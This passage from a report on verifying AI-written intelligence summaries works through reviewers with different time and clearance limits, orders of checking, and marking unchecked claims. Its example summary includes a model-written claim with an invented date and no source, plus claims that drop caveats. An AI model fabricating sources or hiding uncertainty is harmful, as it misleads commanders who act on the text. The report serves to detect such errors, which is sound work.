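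He still catches claim 8. It has no endnote, so he asks the author where the date came from. If she says a colleague told her by phone, she should be able to produce a record, because ODNI requires agencies to keep one for at least a year when a product cites a phone conversation. Here she can produce nothing, so he deletes the sentence. He misses the errors in claims 5 and 6 and should mark claims 4 to 7 as unverified. Nobody has then vouched for the claim the commander most needs, that launchers are at the port.

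The duty officer could do better by first phoning a colleague who belongs to the compartment and sits at the right terminal. She could open the sources for claims 5 and 6, at about five minutes each, while he reads the first three. She would refuse to sign either sentence as written, and he would have time to correct both. Together they would catch all three errors within the half hour, leaving only claims 4 and 7 unverified. But she wouldn't have time to search for contrary reporting, so the image of the empty quay would still be missing.

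If no colleague is free, a verdict-only check could return answers on claims 4 to 7 within the half hour. It should reject claim 6, and also claim 5 if its instructions include checking for lost caveats.

### A branch chief with a day

The branch chief has no access to the compartment but has eight hours. He spends 95 minutes opening the sources for claims 1 to 5 and finds the hearsay in the port official's report. He catches claim 8 for the same reason the duty officer did.

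He sends claims 6 and 7 to someone in the compartment for attestation. She needs about 15 minutes for each, including a search for contrary reporting. She may not be free until the afternoon, so he should ask her before he opens anything himself. She signs claim 7 but refuses to sign claim 6. If she is allowed to tell him that the intercept concerns preparation, he can change claim 6 to "a missile battalion may be preparing to move". Otherwise, he should delete it. Either way, he then has no unverified claims and more than six hours to look for reporting that the summary left out. If nobody is free to sign that day, he should mark both claims as unverified.

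Asking for access himself would probably take too long. Under ICD 501, a steward, the official responsible for a set of information, decides whether someone who has discovered a report may receive it. For an ORCON report, the ordinary deadline of up to seven days would fall well after the commander's decision. But the commander may need the originating agency's permission anyway, because ODNI prohibits operational action based on ORCON information without it. If the intercept is an ORCON report, whoever requests permission could include the wording of claim 6 and ask whether it fairly reflects the report. The agency would then check the sentence while deciding whether the commander may act on the report.

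In this example, time is the tighter limit. The duty officer had permission to see every source but caught only one error by his own reading, while the branch chief, who lacked permission to see the compartment, caught two before anyone signed. With a longer deadline, access becomes the tighter limit. In 175 minutes the duty officer could open all seven sources and find every error himself, but even in a month the branch chief could not find the error in claim 6 without help. If the port official's report had also been in the compartment, the branch chief would have needed the signer for the most important claim too.

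### A ship's officer with only the text

The ship's intelligence officer receives a sanitized copy without endnotes. Claim 8 looks like the other seven, so she has lost the easiest way to catch it. She can test the claims against other evidence, for example by using commercial tracking data to confirm that a cargo ship docked on Tuesday. She can also ask how anyone could know when the launchers would be ready to fire. That may make her doubt claim 8, but she can't show that it is invented, and she has no way to find the errors in claims 5 and 6.

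The summary's thoroughness won't help her much. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared professional situation reports from five disasters with reports that language models wrote from social media posts. For Cyclone Idai, the best machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the human ones, scoring 0.827 against 0.821 for completeness. But across three of the disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day. The posts contained few of those figures, which partly explains the gap, but a reader of the finished text would not see that either. For every disaster and every AI judge, the machine reports were also less likely to include publication dates, the issuing organization and its authority. If the port summary lacks such details, the officer has a good reason to ask for them.

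She could also question the tool. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out conditions under which someone with limited time can decide whether to accept a model's claim by asking for details and checking them. The method doesn't assume the model is honest, but the person must be able to check the details, and the ship's officer can check few details about a closed port. More checks also make her more likely to reject a true claim. Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out the checks.

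Based on her own evidence, she should treat all eight claims as unverified, except perhaps the ship's arrival. If the branch chief has already approved the summary, she needs a record of what he checked. Without one, she may trust the summary because of how it reads. In a CIA (2026) journal article, the author warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and analysts may give them too much weight.

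### Which claim to check first

Suppose the duty officer gets an hour instead of 30 minutes, and nobody is free to help. If he checks the claims in order, he opens the sources for claims 1 to 4 in 55 minutes and finds nothing wrong. If he starts with claim 5, he finds the hearsay after 40 minutes and still has time for the first three. The amount of work is the same, but the commander learns that the launcher report is secondhand only if the officer starts with claim 5.

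He can start with the claim that would change the decision if it were false. The source summary statement may point him to that claim, but if the model wrote the statement, he should choose for himself.

He should also consider how likely each claim is to be wrong and how long it takes to check. One rough method is to multiply the chance of an error by the harm it would do, then divide by the minutes needed. Suppose he gives claim 5 a 20 percent chance of error and a harm of 10, and claim 1 a 2 percent chance and a harm of 1. Claim 5 scores 0.05 and claim 1 scores 0.004, so claim 5 clearly comes first. If he gave both a 5 percent chance of error, the scores would be 0.0125 and 0.01, and the order would hardly matter. Combining trips can also change the order. If he spends 25 of the 40 minutes reaching the terminal, he could open the sources for claims 4 and 5 in one 55-minute trip.

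Some checks take so little time and money that they should come before any ranking. Software can flag claims without endnotes and look up report numbers almost instantly. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that verify citations, found that rule-based lookups cost a fraction of a cent each, about a hundredth as much as asking a language model. It concludes that model-based checkers are worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where people review what the checker flags.

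A checker's flags can also set the order for human review. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) tested this on sentences that people or models had translated into formal logic. Reviewers would start with the most likely errors and end with translations that both their author and an AI judge had accepted. For intelligence summaries, this order could put claim 5 last, because a checker that ignores how a source knew something will not flag the sentence. Reviewers should therefore see the claim that matters most to the decision early, even when no software flags it.

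The tool's writing style also affects how many claims a reviewer can check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, found that people took up to three times as long to verify cited information as answers moved from quoting sources to freely rewriting them. An agency could have its tool quote the source for the two or three main claims and paraphrase the rest. Highlighting the supporting facts also saves time but is riskier. In *HoT* (2025), it cut checking time by almost a quarter, to about 47 seconds per answer, but users recognized only about 55 percent of the wrong answers as wrong.

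### Marking what nobody checked

A mark should tell the reader whether anyone compared the sentence with its source, and if not, why. For claim 4, the duty officer could write "Eight long vehicles stood on the quay on Tuesday night (source not checked, no time)". If the branch chief found no signer for claim 7, he could write "(source not checked, no access)" after it. The reason matters because the commander could solve a lack of time by waiting an hour and a lack of access by finding someone in the compartment. If "no access" would reveal that a compartment exists, both the duty officer and the branch chief should write only "source not checked".

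The mark is separate from the confidence level. A claim can rest on excellent reporting that nobody had time to check, and a reviewer can confirm that a sentence accurately repeats a weak source. Once someone has checked claim 5, it should be reworded as "a source who did not see the launchers reports that eight arrived." Claim 8 needs no mark because nobody can produce a source for it, so it should be removed.

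ODNI already has a similar idea for open-source material. Federal News Network reports that under the 2024 standard, agencies are supposed to minimize sharing of "unevaluated" data and describe whether a source is credible. Xu and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested software that labels claims "insufficient evidence" when the documents neither support nor contradict them. An agency should keep that label distinct from "not checked", since it means that a person or software did check the claim.

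The mark should be in the sentence itself, because a sanitized copy may lose its endnotes. It also has to carry over into the next summary, so ordinary software should copy it from one document to the next, as with source descriptors.

Marks are least useful when there are too many. If four of the seven claims are marked, as in the duty officer's first version, the commander learns mainly that the review was short. With only two marks, both on less important claims, he can see that someone has checked what he is relying on. After release, the duty officer should check the claims he skipped and report any errors to the commander. ODNI's 30-day deadline for adding missing sources to an urgent assessment doesn't require this.

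### The practices side by side

The table compares the practices discussed so far. The times are the illustrative ones used above, except for official deadlines. The last three columns show whether a practice still works under each obstacle.

| Practice | What the reviewer must see | Time | Failures it can catch | Without permission | Without time or terminal | Original out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
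| Reading the source | The whole report | 5 to 40 minutes per claim | Invented citation, unsupported claim, lost caveat | No | No | No |
| Read-in or originator's release | The whole report, once approved | Up to 7 days for ORCON, no figure for read-ins | Same as reading | Yes, if granted | No | No |
| Tearline or quotation | The released extract | Minutes | Some unsupported claims, caveats the extract keeps | Yes | Partly | Only if the holder releases one |
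| Search limited to shared permissions | Every source the tool used | 5 to 40 minutes per claim | Same as reading, but can cause omissions | By leaving sources out | No | By leaving sources out |
| Catalogue lookup | Report number and catalogue | Seconds | Invented citation | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Attestation | Exact claim, general caveat, signer's name | 5 to 15 minutes of the signer's time per claim | All four, as far as the signer searched | Yes | If a signer is free | Only if the holder signs |
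| Verdict-only check | Claim, report number, answer | Seconds | Invented citation, unsupported claim, lost caveat if instructed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software search for contrary passages | Corrected draft | No figure | Omitted contrary reporting | Yes, through cleared authors | Partly | No |
| Two cleared readers interpret a passage separately | Whether they agree | No figure | Unsupported claim based on an ambiguous passage | Yes | Partly | No |
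| Hash and retrieval log | Hash, or notice of a withdrawn report | Seconds to record, longer to inspect | Omissions, when an inspector reads the log | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Outside evidence | Other reporting on the subject | Minutes to hours | Implausible claims, some omissions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared-origin check | "Shared origin" or "none found" | Seconds | None of the four, but exposes circular reporting | Yes | Yes | No |
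| Sampling audit | Error rate | 15 minutes per sampled claim, in advance | All four as rates, with a separate sample for omissions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test on invented reports | Test result | In advance, after each model change | All four as rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marking as unverified | Record of what others checked | Seconds | None, but warns the reader | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Few practices work when the reviewer cannot get the original. If a foreign service withholds a transcript, he should ask that service to sign off on the exact sentence. If it refuses, he can look for outside evidence and mark the claim as unverified, but he shouldn't spend his half hour seeking access to a document that nobody on his side holds.
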